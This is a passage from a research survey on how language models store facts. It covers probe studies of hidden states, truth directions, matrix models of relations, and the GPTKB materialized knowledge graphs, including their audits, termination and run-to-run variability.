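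A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's hidden states. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the state by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of states, and statements whose states lie further along it get a higher score. Training a probe doesn't change the model.

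### How far a fact moves when the question changes

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how much the hidden state for a fact changes when the same question is presented differently. Their test's 4,411 items are 2,592 facts from 21 relations and 1,819 mathematics problems. Each item appears in its original form and in versions that change the wording, format, surrounding text or language, for a total of 76,766 queries. Twenty people checked that the versions kept the same meaning and answer. The team ran the queries on 16 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

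For each query, Shi and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token before the answer and averaged the states for all versions of the same kind. Asking in Japanese, for example, moves the states of all facts in a similar way, so comparing these averages directly would be misleading. They therefore fitted a transformation that shifts, rotates and rescales the Japanese states to match the original ones as closely as possible. They fitted it on other items before applying it to the item in question, so that it could not make that item look artificially stable. These shared changes accounted for 93% to 96% of the squared movement.

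The remaining drift belongs to the individual item, but it needs a scale. The team divided it by the median distance between different items of the same type, such as two different people's birthplaces. They took the median over the kinds of query and averaged it over the last quarter of the layers. If D is the result, the stability score is

stability = 1 / (1 + D)

An item that doesn't drift scores 1. If it drifts a quarter of the typical distance between two facts, it scores 1/1.25 = 0.8. A score of 0.5 means D = 1, so changing the question moves the fact's state by the typical distance between two facts.

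Many facts drift that far. The table shows the average stability of facts for each model, from smallest to largest within each family.

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3, 7, 14, 32) | 0.355 | 0.407 | 0.445 | 0.394 |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13, 32) | 0.302 | 0.455 | 0.562 | 0.440 |
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12, 27) | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.519 | 0.586 |
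| Llama 3 (1, 3, 8, 70) | 0.427 | 0.546 | 0.576 | 0.638 |

The models may still distinguish most facts even though nine of the 16 averages are below 0.5, because a state has thousands of dimensions and can drift without moving toward another fact. For example, if the states for two facts are 1 apart and one drifts by 1 at right angles to the line between them, it is still closer to its starting point (a distance of 1) than to the other state (√2, or about 1.41).

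Stability rose steadily with size only in the Llama family. Between the 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on facts rose from 86.5% to 90.3%, but stability fell from 0.562 to 0.440. The ranking of models also depends on the method. When Shi and colleagues used the raw hidden states instead of first mapping all layers into a common space, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original.

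A second score measures whether facts keep the same arrangement relative to each other when the query changes. For example, it tests whether Ida's state is closer to Nora's than to Per's both in the original wording and in Japanese. For each relation, the team ranked all pairs of items by distance under two kinds of query and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. On facts, the models averaged between 0.80 and 0.92, so the arrangement largely stays the same even where individual facts drift a long way.

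The subject's name could explain this result more simply than a single store behind all the wordings. The name is usually the same, or nearly so, in every version of a question, and two similar names could produce similar states whatever the model knows about the people. Shi and colleagues found that replacing a fact with another one changed both scores much more than rewording did. But the replacement had a different subject as well as a different answer, so this check doesn't separate the effect of the name from that of the fact.

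Stable items were more likely to get correct answers on kinds of query that were not used to measure their stability. The team took items that a model had answered correctly in their original form, set aside one kind of query at a time, and calculated stability from the other kinds. On the queries set aside, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 83.8% of the time for items with high stability and 66.3% for items with low stability. This correlation does not show that stability leads to correct answers, because facts that appear often in the training text could be both more stable and easier to answer.

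The scores also add little to predictions made from the output alone. Shi and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well they could predict failures. AUROC is the chance that a predictor rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen 2.5 7B, output features alone gave an AUROC of 0.715, and adding both stability scores raised it to 0.733. The scores also don't measure correctness, so a model that reliably links Ida to the wrong city would count as stable.

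One experiment tested cause and effect by replacing the hidden state at the last token of a reworded question with the state from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the correct answer in 87% of cases, compared with 7% when the replacement came from a different item with the same relation. States near the output clearly determine the answer, but the model has already looked the fact up by that point, so the experiment doesn't show whether different wordings used the same store.

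### Relations as matrices

The models that Kim and colleagues trained on invented families give a clearer picture of what a single store could look like. Some of these models could infer missing parents and others could not, and the team looked for a difference in their hidden states. They tested whether each relation r acts as a matrix M_r that links the vector s for a subject to the vector o for an object:

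score = sᵀ M_r o

The score should be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. This form is attractive because two matrix operations correspond to two rules of logic. Transposing a matrix (swapping its rows and columns) should produce the inverse relation, and multiplying two matrices should produce the composed relation.

In an example with three people, Ida, Marta and Jonas each have a vector with a single 1, so a matrix has one row and one column per person. The matrix for "mother" has a 1 in Ida's row and Marta's column because Marta is Ida's mother. The matrix for "husband" has a 1 in Marta's row and Jonas's column.

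- Transposing "husband" moves the 1 to Jonas's row and Marta's column. This is the matrix for "wife".
- Multiplying "mother" by "husband" leads from Ida to Marta and from Marta to Jonas, which leaves a 1 in Ida's row and Jonas's column. This is the matrix for "father".
- Multiplying "father" by "wife" leads from Ida to Jonas and back to Marta, which gives "mother" again.

In a real model, each person's vector has many nonzero numbers (896 here), so Kim and colleagues had to estimate the matrices. They fitted one per relation on the members of 125 families and tested it on 125 other families. In models that had overcome the reversal curse, the matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, against a chance level of one in three. In the other models, they did poorly in every layer. Two simpler descriptions, in which a relation adds a fixed vector to the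 subject's vector or applies a linear map to it, stayed near or below chance in both groups of models.

Transposing and multiplying the fitted matrices also worked in the successful models and failed in the others, but the transpose test is weaker evidence than the product test. In the data, the wife facts are exactly the husband facts with subject and object swapped, and the fitting formula treats rows and columns alike. The fitted matrix for "wife" is therefore the transpose of the one for "husband" if both use the same penalty on large entries. But the fitting does not guarantee that "mother" times "husband" will pick out fathers.

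If a network used such a matrix, it would need to store a marriage only once to answer questions about either spouse, and changing that stored fact would change both answers. This fits the editing results, in which the accuracy of the matrices predicted how far an edit spread to implied facts (R² = 0.94). But Kim and colleagues did not interfere with the matrices to see whether the answers changed, so the structure could accompany correct inference without causing it. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, whereas the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. The team suggests that edits work best in layers where the structure is still forming.

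The setting is also unusually favorable. The models are small and were trained only on family facts, each in a single fixed format. Every couple has exactly one son and one daughter, so each of the eight relations has one correct answer. Detkov and Thomson's networks mostly lost the ability to recover inverse facts when parents had several children, a problem this design avoids. Kim and colleagues say they have not checked whether large models contain the same structure, and they doubt that any one structure covers all knowledge.

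### Directions that mark truth

A direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones would let an auditor check a triple without relying on the model's reply. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported such directions in 2023, and some transfer well to other kinds of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with classifiers that see only the wording. A probe trained on statements about which of two things is larger or smaller correctly judged 97% of statements about Spanish translations, compared with 49% for a wording-only classifier.

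The probes did poorly on inverse relations, however. When trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the probe was right 7% of the time for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% of the time for one with 70 billion. A score of 7% is far worse than guessing, as one would expect if the probe tracked which of the two things is larger instead of whether the statement is true.

Negation causes a similar reversal. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, the probes separated true from false affirmative sentences almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified nearly all negated sentences, labelling "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. These probes may detect only whether the city and the country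 belong together. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. For statements that require counting or arithmetic, the direction separating true from false became clear in later layers. The direction also changed when the prompt told the model to judge correctness.

The surrounding text also affects how probes score a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by placing another statement before the one being scored. Some of their probes learn from statements labeled true or false, while others use no labels and rely only on the constraint that the probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to one.

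A good probe should respond to relevant information, but its truth score for (Ida, born in, Bergen) may also depend on text that has nothing to do with Ida. With Llama 2 7B, one supervised probe gave science answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. Replacing the premise with random characters moved the probability by about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise had 90% of the effect. Training the probe on examples that included premises reduced the effect to 52% for random characters and 58% for unrelated premises.

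Schouten and colleagues also moved the hidden state of a premise toward "false" along the same direction. The probability that the probe assigned to statements that followed from the premise then fell by about ten percentage points, so the direction seems to play some part in how the model processes related statements. They did not measure this effect in the model's answers.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why truth and context might be linked. In the simplified network it analyzes, a truth direction arises because it helps predict text. When the context is truthful, the network can assign higher probability to the facts it has learned. A direction that develops for this purpose would naturally depend on the preceding text.

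### Right answers that a model does not give

If a probe can pick out a correct answer that the model doesn't produce, the model may store more than it can express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this hidden knowledge. It measures what a model knows about a question by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct one scores higher. It then compares scores from the model's output with scores from a linear probe on the model's hidden states.

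One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Of Gemma 2 9B's six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct, and "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" are wrong. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the score is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. Ranked by the model's probability of producing each answer, "BMW" came first with 0.761, "Volvo" second with 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" last. "Volvo" ranked above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so the score was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones and scored 8/8.

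The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher in relative terms than the best score from the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

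This is a stricter test than counting a fact as known if the model is correct under at least one wording, because a lucky guess is not enough. But the probe was trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, and the output scores had no such training, which may explain some of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues' definition covers all paraphrases, but they used only one wording per question to save computation, so they did not test whether the hidden ranking holds when a question is reworded. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

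In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about much larger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four separate questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, the models in the study recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know.

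The definitions create part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, and as known if it passes all four other tasks. If a model passed each task for 95% of facts, independently of the other tasks, it would encode 99.8% of facts (1 − 0.05²) but know only 81% (0.95⁴), even though all six tasks were equally hard.

Models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model stores the fact but can't recall it in reverse. However, the list also supplies the missing name, so a model that stored the fact in only one direction would give the same result.

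### Decodable facts and facts the model uses

A probe that finds a fact in a hidden state shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. With enough labeled examples, a probe can combine pieces of information that the model never combines. It can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with truth, such as how familiar a name is.

Several studies have found that probes add less than their raw accuracy suggests. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that accounting for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, and slightly worsened predictions for obscure items.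 The paper points out that correctness depends on the world as well as on the answer, so a model need not represent it. The gain varies with the task and the strength of the baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports mostly small gains, but a clearer one of about 0.04 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions.

Another control is to train the probe on a different model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) used probes to predict from hidden states whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, probes trained on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. Models tend to get the same questions right, so such a probe may mostly measure how hard a question is. Another problem is that the internal states for one kind of false answer largely overlap with those for correct answers,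 according to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned.

To find out whether different wordings of a prompt draw on the same store, researchers have to change what one wording retrieves and see whether the answers to the others change too. Edits to a model's weights come close to this. In Shi and colleagues' tests on LLaMA 2 7B, the ROME method changed the answer to the original prompt in 99.9% of cases but the answers to paraphrases in only 67.4%. If all the wordings drew on one store and ROME had rewritten it, the two figures should be about equal. But ROME may instead leave the old fact in place and add a new response to one kind of prompt, which would produce the same gap even in a model with a single store.

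Still, paraphrases follow an edit much more often than reversed questions do. After ROME edits, two-thirds of paraphrases got the new answer. But in most of the models with the reversal curse that Kim and colleagues tested, editing the answer about a husband did not change the answer about the wife. These results and Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence of separate entries for the two directions make it likely that different wordings of a question share much of their storage and that the two directions of a relation often do not.

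## Attempts to write out a model's knowledge as one graph

Materialization means prompting a model repeatedly and storing its answers as one explicit knowledge graph. The model's answers determine what to ask about next, whereas in most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the facts in advance. A simple database query can then count many of the omissions and contradictions in the graph.

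### How materialization works

The procedure resembles a web crawler that follows entities (people, places, organizations and other named things) instead of web pages:

1. Researchers choose a seed entity, such as Marta.
2. A program asks the model for all the facts it knows about Marta as a list of triples, which might include (Marta, spouse of, Jonas) and (Marta, occupation, teacher).
3. The program asks a model which of the objects are named entities. Jonas is one, but "teacher" is not.
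4. Each new entity joins a queue, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 for everything in the queue. Entities one link from the seed form the first layer, those two links away form the second, and so on.
5. The crawl ends when the queue is empty or the researchers stop it.
6. The program merges different names for the same relation or entity, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

When Jonas reaches the front of the queue, his list should include (Jonas, spouse of, Marta). The program doesn't show the model its earlier list for Marta, so the two lists will agree only if the model's answers are consistent.

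*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) presented LMCRAWL, an early crawler of this kind, built for GPT-3. LMCRAWL prompted GPT-3 for the relations that apply to an entity, then for the objects of each relation in several wordings, and kept only objects that at least two wordings produced. The prompts also included examples of when to answer "Don't know". Together, these measures raised the share of correct facts within two links of the seed from 43% to 82% on the main test set. The graphs were small, with about 70 facts each for a set of well-known seeds. Cohen and colleagues suggested checking whether "father of" and "child of" agree, but left this to later work.

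### From GPTKB to GPTKB Studio

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) scaled the method up to 101 million triples, named GPTKB, by asking for all of an entity's facts in a single prompt. This meant giving up LMCRAWL's check across wordings. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with a stronger model, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) introduced GPTKB 2.0, which uses a new method for telling entities apart.

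| Graph | Source of the facts | Triples | Entities | Cost | Running time | Triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 75.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days | 92.8% |

The last column comes from automatic checks of 1,000 triples against web pages. For the first GPTKB, these checks rated another 61% of triples plausible but unconfirmed.

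The first two versions merged relation names after the crawl. The program converted each name into a vector, found the most similar name among the more frequent relations, and merged the two if their similarity exceeded a threshold:

threshold = 1.4 × log(uses of this relation) / log(uses of the most common relation)

The threshold had to stay between 0.75 and 0.95. In the first GPTKB, the most common relation had about 3 million uses. A relation with 10,000 uses therefore needed a similarity of 0.86, and any relation with fewer than about 3,000 uses needed only 0.75. This method removes many duplicates, but it compares names and ignores direction. For example, "founder" and "founder of" have very similar names, although one is the inverse of the other.

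The older graphs had a similar problem with entities. They mostly identified an entity by its name, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* became one node, while New York City and the Big Apple could become two. In GPTKB 2.0, every entity has an identifier and a short description as well as a name. When the program meets "Munich" as an object, it retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names and asks GPT-5-mini which of them, if any, the triple refers to. In (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), the context points to the film, so the program creates a new entity and has GPT-5.1 describe it. A further check compares this description with those of entities that have exactly the same name. This check is especially important for some names, since 309 different entities in the graph are called "Faculty of Law".

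This process reduced about 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. The graph had 365 members of the eurozone when names served as identifiers, and has 30 with the new method. The actual number is 21. In manual checks, 98% of the merges between identical names and 91% of those between different names were correct.

The rise in accuracy from 75.5% to 92.8% probably overstates how much the model's facts improved. In *GPTKB 2.0*, a paper about the graph's web interface, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) hid the entity descriptions from the judge, and the share of triples judged true fell to 80.0%. GPTKB v1.5 has no such descriptions, so 80.0% is the fairer figure to compare with its 75.5%, although the judging methods also differed. A large part of the gain seems to come from making clear which entity a triple is about, such as which Munich.

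Each of these three graphs comes from a single run with one model, one seed and one language. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, November 2026) presents a web tool that makes it easier to repeat such runs. Users choose a model, topic, seed and language, watch the graph grow, and can inspect every decision to merge two names. On a set of narrow topics, 78% of the merges were correct (95% confidence interval 66% to 89%). The incorrect merges typically joined related but distinct things, such as the Babylonian god Shamash and "Sonnengott", the German word for a sun god.

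### The case for an epistemic twin

Simon Razniewski and colleagues, who built the GPTKB graphs, argue for them in *Epistemic Twins* (2026). An epistemic twin is a human-readable symbolic approximation of a language model. They argue that benchmarks and mechanistic interpretability, which traces outputs back to a network's weights, are both limited because "one must know what to look for to find it". A twin would let people study a model's knowledge, or beliefs, without first choosing a hypothesis. Giordano and colleagues report a further proposal that developers should eventually release a twin with every model, as many now do with model cards, which document a model's properties and limits.

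One advantage of a graph is that researchers can count the entities in it. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT whether it knows more about Chinese or Canadian entities, and it replied that it probably knows more about Chinese ones. But GPTKB v1.5 contains more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones.

Such counts can mislead, however. Ghosh and colleagues also judge ChatGPT wrong for replying that it would know of more males than females, because GPTKB v1.5 records "female" 196,000 times and "male" 168,000 times. But the graph gives a gender for only about 22% of people, so the count may reflect when the model mentions gender rather than whom it knows about. In GPTKB 2.0, males outnumber females, by about 70,000 to 34,000. Without repeated runs, one can't tell whether the newer model or the new procedure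 caused this reversal.

Hu and colleagues wrote that the first GPTKB could just as well be called a "belief base" as a "knowledge base", because it contains false and inconsistent statements. They describe GPTKB 2.0 as an approximation of the model's factual beliefs.

### The audit of GPTKB v1.5

Ghosh and colleagues put the accuracy of GPTKB v1.5 at 75%, or 80.5% if plausible triples count. They had Llama 3.1 70B judge each triple from five search results. Hu and colleagues manually checked 100 triples and also found 75% correct, but only 14% incorrect, with the rest undecidable. Accuracy ranged from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for locations, and it did not fall noticeably in the deeper layers, where fewer entities appear in Wikidata.

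The audit contrasts this with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a popular benchmark. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions selected by people, whereas GPTKB is built by prompting the model for facts about anything it mentions, including very obscure subjects. The gap therefore doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues also examined 50 triples that they could not verify by hand. In 32, the object was wrong, though usually related to the right one. For example, the graph lists William McKinley as a representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he represented the 17th. Nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent, and the other nine had dubious relations, probably from faulty merging.

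Only 23% of sibling triples and 16% of spouse triples in the graph also appear in the reverse direction. The spouse figure was lower in the first GPTKB, where only 8,000 of 318,000 triples (2.5%) were in symmetric pairs. Only 6,000 of that graph's 61,000 "parent company" triples had a matching "subsidiary" triple.

A reverse link may be missing because the crawl stopped before it reached Jonas, or because the program did not classify "Jonas" as a named entity. The model may also have left the marriage out of a short list, because the GPTKB prompt suggests returning only 5 or 10 facts for less popular subjects. To test whether incomplete questioning explains the gaps, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples without a reverse and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing object. It returned the right person in 9% of cases and nothing in 13%. They classed the remaining 78% as hallucinations.

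Asking again would therefore have left most of the gaps unfilled. If the model recovered 9% of all missing spouse links, the share of symmetric triples would rise from 16% to about 29%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, but their test doesn't show this. The model may only have failed to recall the name, as GPT-4 did with Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Asking "Is Jonas married to Marta?" would distinguish between the two explanations.

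The audit found several other faults:

- **Duplicates:** About 124,000 entities are other names for entities already in the graph, which inflates the total by at least 2%. This counts only names that the model itself listed as aliases, so the true figure is probably higher.
- **Type mismatches:** In over 4,000 family triples, a fictional character has a real relative or the reverse. The wife of Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton*, for instance, appears in the graph as a real person.
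- **Mixed objects:** The relation "children" sometimes has names as objects and sometimes numbers.
- **Language clusters:** About 91.5% of the content is in English. Of the paths that lead from an English entity to a non-English one, only 22.6% return to English, and for Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew the share is below 10%.
- **False symmetry:** "Founder", "author" and "abbreviation" appear to hold in both directions, because the program merged relations such as "founder" and "founder of".

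The false symmetry shows how merging relation names can turn correct answers into nonsense. Suppose Ida founded a company called Nordlys, and the model correctly returns (Nordlys, founder, Ida) in one list and (Ida, founder of, Nordlys) in another. When the program merges "founder of" into "founder", the second triple becomes (Ida, founder, Nordlys), which means that the company founded Ida, an answer the model never gave.

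### Omissions, contradictions and artefacts

These faults need different remedies, so it helps to sort them into omissions, contradictions and artefacts (faults that the extraction procedure introduced). The table also includes an example from the first GPTKB, which has five separate entries for the river Elbe.

| Finding | Kind of fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 84% of spouse triples and 77% of sibling triples have no reverse | Omission | The reverse follows from what is already in the graph |
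| When asked again for a missing spouse, the model gives an answer classed as a hallucination | Probably a contradiction | A different name conflicts with the earlier answer, unless someone remarried |
| The Elbe is 1,094 km long in three entries and 1,091 km in two | Contradiction | A river has one length under a given way of measuring |
| The same entity appears under several names | Artefact | The program used names as identifiers |
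| A fictional character's wife appears as a real person | Artefact | Two people with the same name share a node |
| "Children" has both names and numbers as objects | Mostly an artefact | One relation name covers two relations |
| "Founder" holds in both directions | Artefact | The program merged a relation with its inverse |
| Few paths lead from other languages back to English | Omission or artefact | The link may be missing, or one thing may have a node in each language |

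A missing triple contradicts the rest of a graph only if the graph is assumed to be complete. Many ordinary databases make this closed-world assumption, under which any triple that is not in the database counts as false. A graph with (Marta, spouse of, Jonas) but without the reverse would then contradict itself, and 84% of the spouse triples in GPTKB v1.5 would be contradictory in this way. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple is unknown. This is the right assumption for GPTKB, whose builders describe it as a lower bound on what the model knows.

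In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) extracted encyclopedias from three models. They likewise hold that a fact missing from an article is not evidence that the model lacks it, because each article comes from a single attempt.

GPTKB 2.0 must have many gaps of this kind. It has 38.4 million triples and an average of 38.4 per entity, which implies that only about 1 million of its 1.6 million entities have triples of their own. The program recorded no facts about the other 600,000 or so, which appear only as objects, so their reverse links are missing.

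Part of a graph can still be complete. If the model's answers include a count of one child for Marta but the names of both Ida and Nora, they conflict. If they include a count of two but only Ida's name, a name is missing but the answers don't conflict. Numbers in the "children" relation are useful for finding such gaps, provided that the graph stores them under a separate relation.

The 78 hallucinated spouses matter more than the gaps. Suppose GPTKB contains (Marta, spouse of, Jonas), but GPT-4.1 outputs "Karin" when asked for Jonas's wife. The graph looks merely incomplete because the program never obtained the second answer, but the model's two answers give Jonas different wives. Some of these cases will be remarriages or namesakes, and in others the original triple may be wrong, since about a fifth of GPTKB's triples are false. Ghosh and colleagues don't give the breakdown. Even so,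 a crawl that finds few contradictions may have included few questions whose answers could conflict.

Better merging also exposes contradictions. While the Elbe has five entries, none with more than one length, a program that checks each entity separately finds no conflict. After merging, the different lengths appear in the same entry and the program can detect the contradiction. GPTKB 2.0 could therefore contain more visible contradictions per entity than its predecessors even if the model behind it is more consistent. Its main evaluation covers the accuracy of individual triples and of the merging, but not whether the triples contradict each other.

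A reasoner that adds missing reverse links will also copy errors. If (Marta, spouse of, Jonas) is false, the reasoner will add (Jonas, spouse of, Marta), which is also false. Repairing contradictions requires another method, such as a constraint solver that chooses which answers to change.

### Whether the extraction ends

A crawl has extracted everything it can reach only when its queue is empty, and none of the three large GPTKB runs emptied its queue. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) studied whether the queue empties, using small graphs on three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40 index of German companies. They instructed the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic.

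With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs ended, 10 for each topic. The Babylon runs took about three hours and 20 layers and found roughly 1,670 entities. Runs with other seeds or more randomness also ended. When the team tried ten prompt languages, the runs in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours. They kept producing slight variations on existing entities, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" after "government of Elam".

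The choice of model also affected whether runs ended. Runs with gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B ended within about an hour, but those with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and the small European model Teuken did not. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples when the team stopped it, against fewer than 12,000 in a typical GPT-4.1-mini run. The endless runs produced made-up database identifiers, off-topic content, or loops such as "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu". The size of these graphs depends more on how long the program ran than on how much knowledge the model has.

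Later results from Giordano and colleagues suggest that whether a run terminates depends on the whole setup, not only on the model or language. In their tests, Llama 3.3 70B finished its German and Italian runs about Babylon, while gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in an hour in the earlier study, reached a six-hour limit. Their largest run, about Germany, ended after 6.3 days with 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples.

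Giordano and Razniewski suggest that, in a crawl without a topic limit, a topic should be finished about 20 layers after the crawl first reaches it. The first GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5 both stopped after 10 layers, so by this rule one can't assume any topic in them is complete. A narrow topic that the crawl reached early may be, though. The DAX 40 runs, for example, needed only eight layers.

### How much the graph changes between runs

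Giordano and Razniewski measured the overlap between runs with the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two runs find 100 entities each and share 50, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. They also measured semantic matches, the share of entity names with an identical or nearly identical counterpart in the other run, based on the similarity of the names' vectors. The table shows the averages for Babylon. The standard setting was GPT-4.1-mini with English prompts and a temperature of 0, which should minimize randomness.

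| What changed between runs | Jaccard similarity of entity names | Semantic matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3 |
| Seed | 0.33 | 57.9 |
| Temperature raised to 1 | 0.32 | 57.2 |
| Model | 0.27 | 49.7 |
| Language | 0.01 | 21.8 |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28.1 |

The row for models covers only those whose runs ended. Machine translation adds noise, so the last row probably understates the overlap between languages.

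Changing the seed or temperature alters the resulting graphs no more than repeating a run does. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the method is highly robust to both changes, but its stability is already low, since two runs with identical settings share only about half of their entity names. Similarity was higher for the other two topics, at 0.41 for *The Big Bang Theory* and 0.51 for the DAX 40. Popular entities were also more stable. In the Babylon graphs, the similarity was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata.

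The study also describes the extracted knowledge as "consistent but variably expressed", but its figures give only limited support for this. If the runs differed mainly in wording, nearly all names should have a semantic match, but only 58.3% do. In one comparison, 1,060 entities from the first run had no exact match in the second, and only 152 of those had a close match.

Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 of the missing entities. Five were in the second run under a slightly different name, and in two cases the program had classed the name as an ordinary phrase. The other 13 were missing because the second run lacked the entity or relation that had led to them in the first. For example, the entity "Celestial Bull" had facts in only two of the ten runs, but both runs contained the same seven triples. Much of the variation thus comes from which questions the program asks, and a missing entity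 is weak evidence of how the model would have answered.

The answers also vary when the question stays the same. Hammurabi was the seed in all ten runs, so the program always asked about him in the same way, yet the number of triples ranged from 14 to 40. The first two runs returned 32 and 33 triples but had only seven in common. Answers about Vannevar Bush, the seed of the large GPTKB runs, varied less. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about him 100 times, and 52 of the replies had about 21 triples each. The average overlap among those 52 replies was 0.67, but together they contained 79 different triples, almost four times as many as a typical reply.

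For whole graphs, the published counts of how many runs contain each triple make it possible to work out the average overlap between two runs:

| Topic | Triples in an average run | In any of 10 runs | In at least 3 | In at least 6 | In all 10 | Share of a run's triples found in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 11,671 | 53,320 | 12,738 | 4,877 | 1,160 | 36% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 1,137 | 4,631 | 1,295 | 602 | 171 | 43% |
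| DAX 40 | 1,656 | 5,999 | 2,056 | 874 | 302 | 47% |

Most of the distinct Babylon triples, 61%, appeared in only one run. These counts require identical wording, so they understate the agreement in meaning.

Nobody has set a threshold for when such a result counts as the model's graph, and the right threshold depends on how the graph will be used. An auditor who treats a missing triple as a gap in the model's knowledge needs almost every triple to return when the crawl is repeated. At 95% overlap, one triple in 20 would still disappear by chance. The results for all three topics fail to meet even a very lenient standard, which is that more than half of the triples return in the same words.

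An auditor who wants to compare models needs runs of the same model to be much more alike than runs of different models. On the Babylon topic they are only slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.33 for the same model and 0.27 for different models, although the second average probably includes a few same-model pairs. The gap may be larger in crawls without a topic limit. In the encyclopedias of Saeed and Razniewski, which all grew from the same seed, only 7.3% of subjects appeared for all three models. But without repeated runs of each model, that figure doesn't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

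Combining several runs increases agreement. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group, the semantic matches between groups rose to 75%. For the graphs they released, they kept every triple that appeared in at least three of ten runs. The resulting Babylon graph is slightly larger than the graph from an average run.

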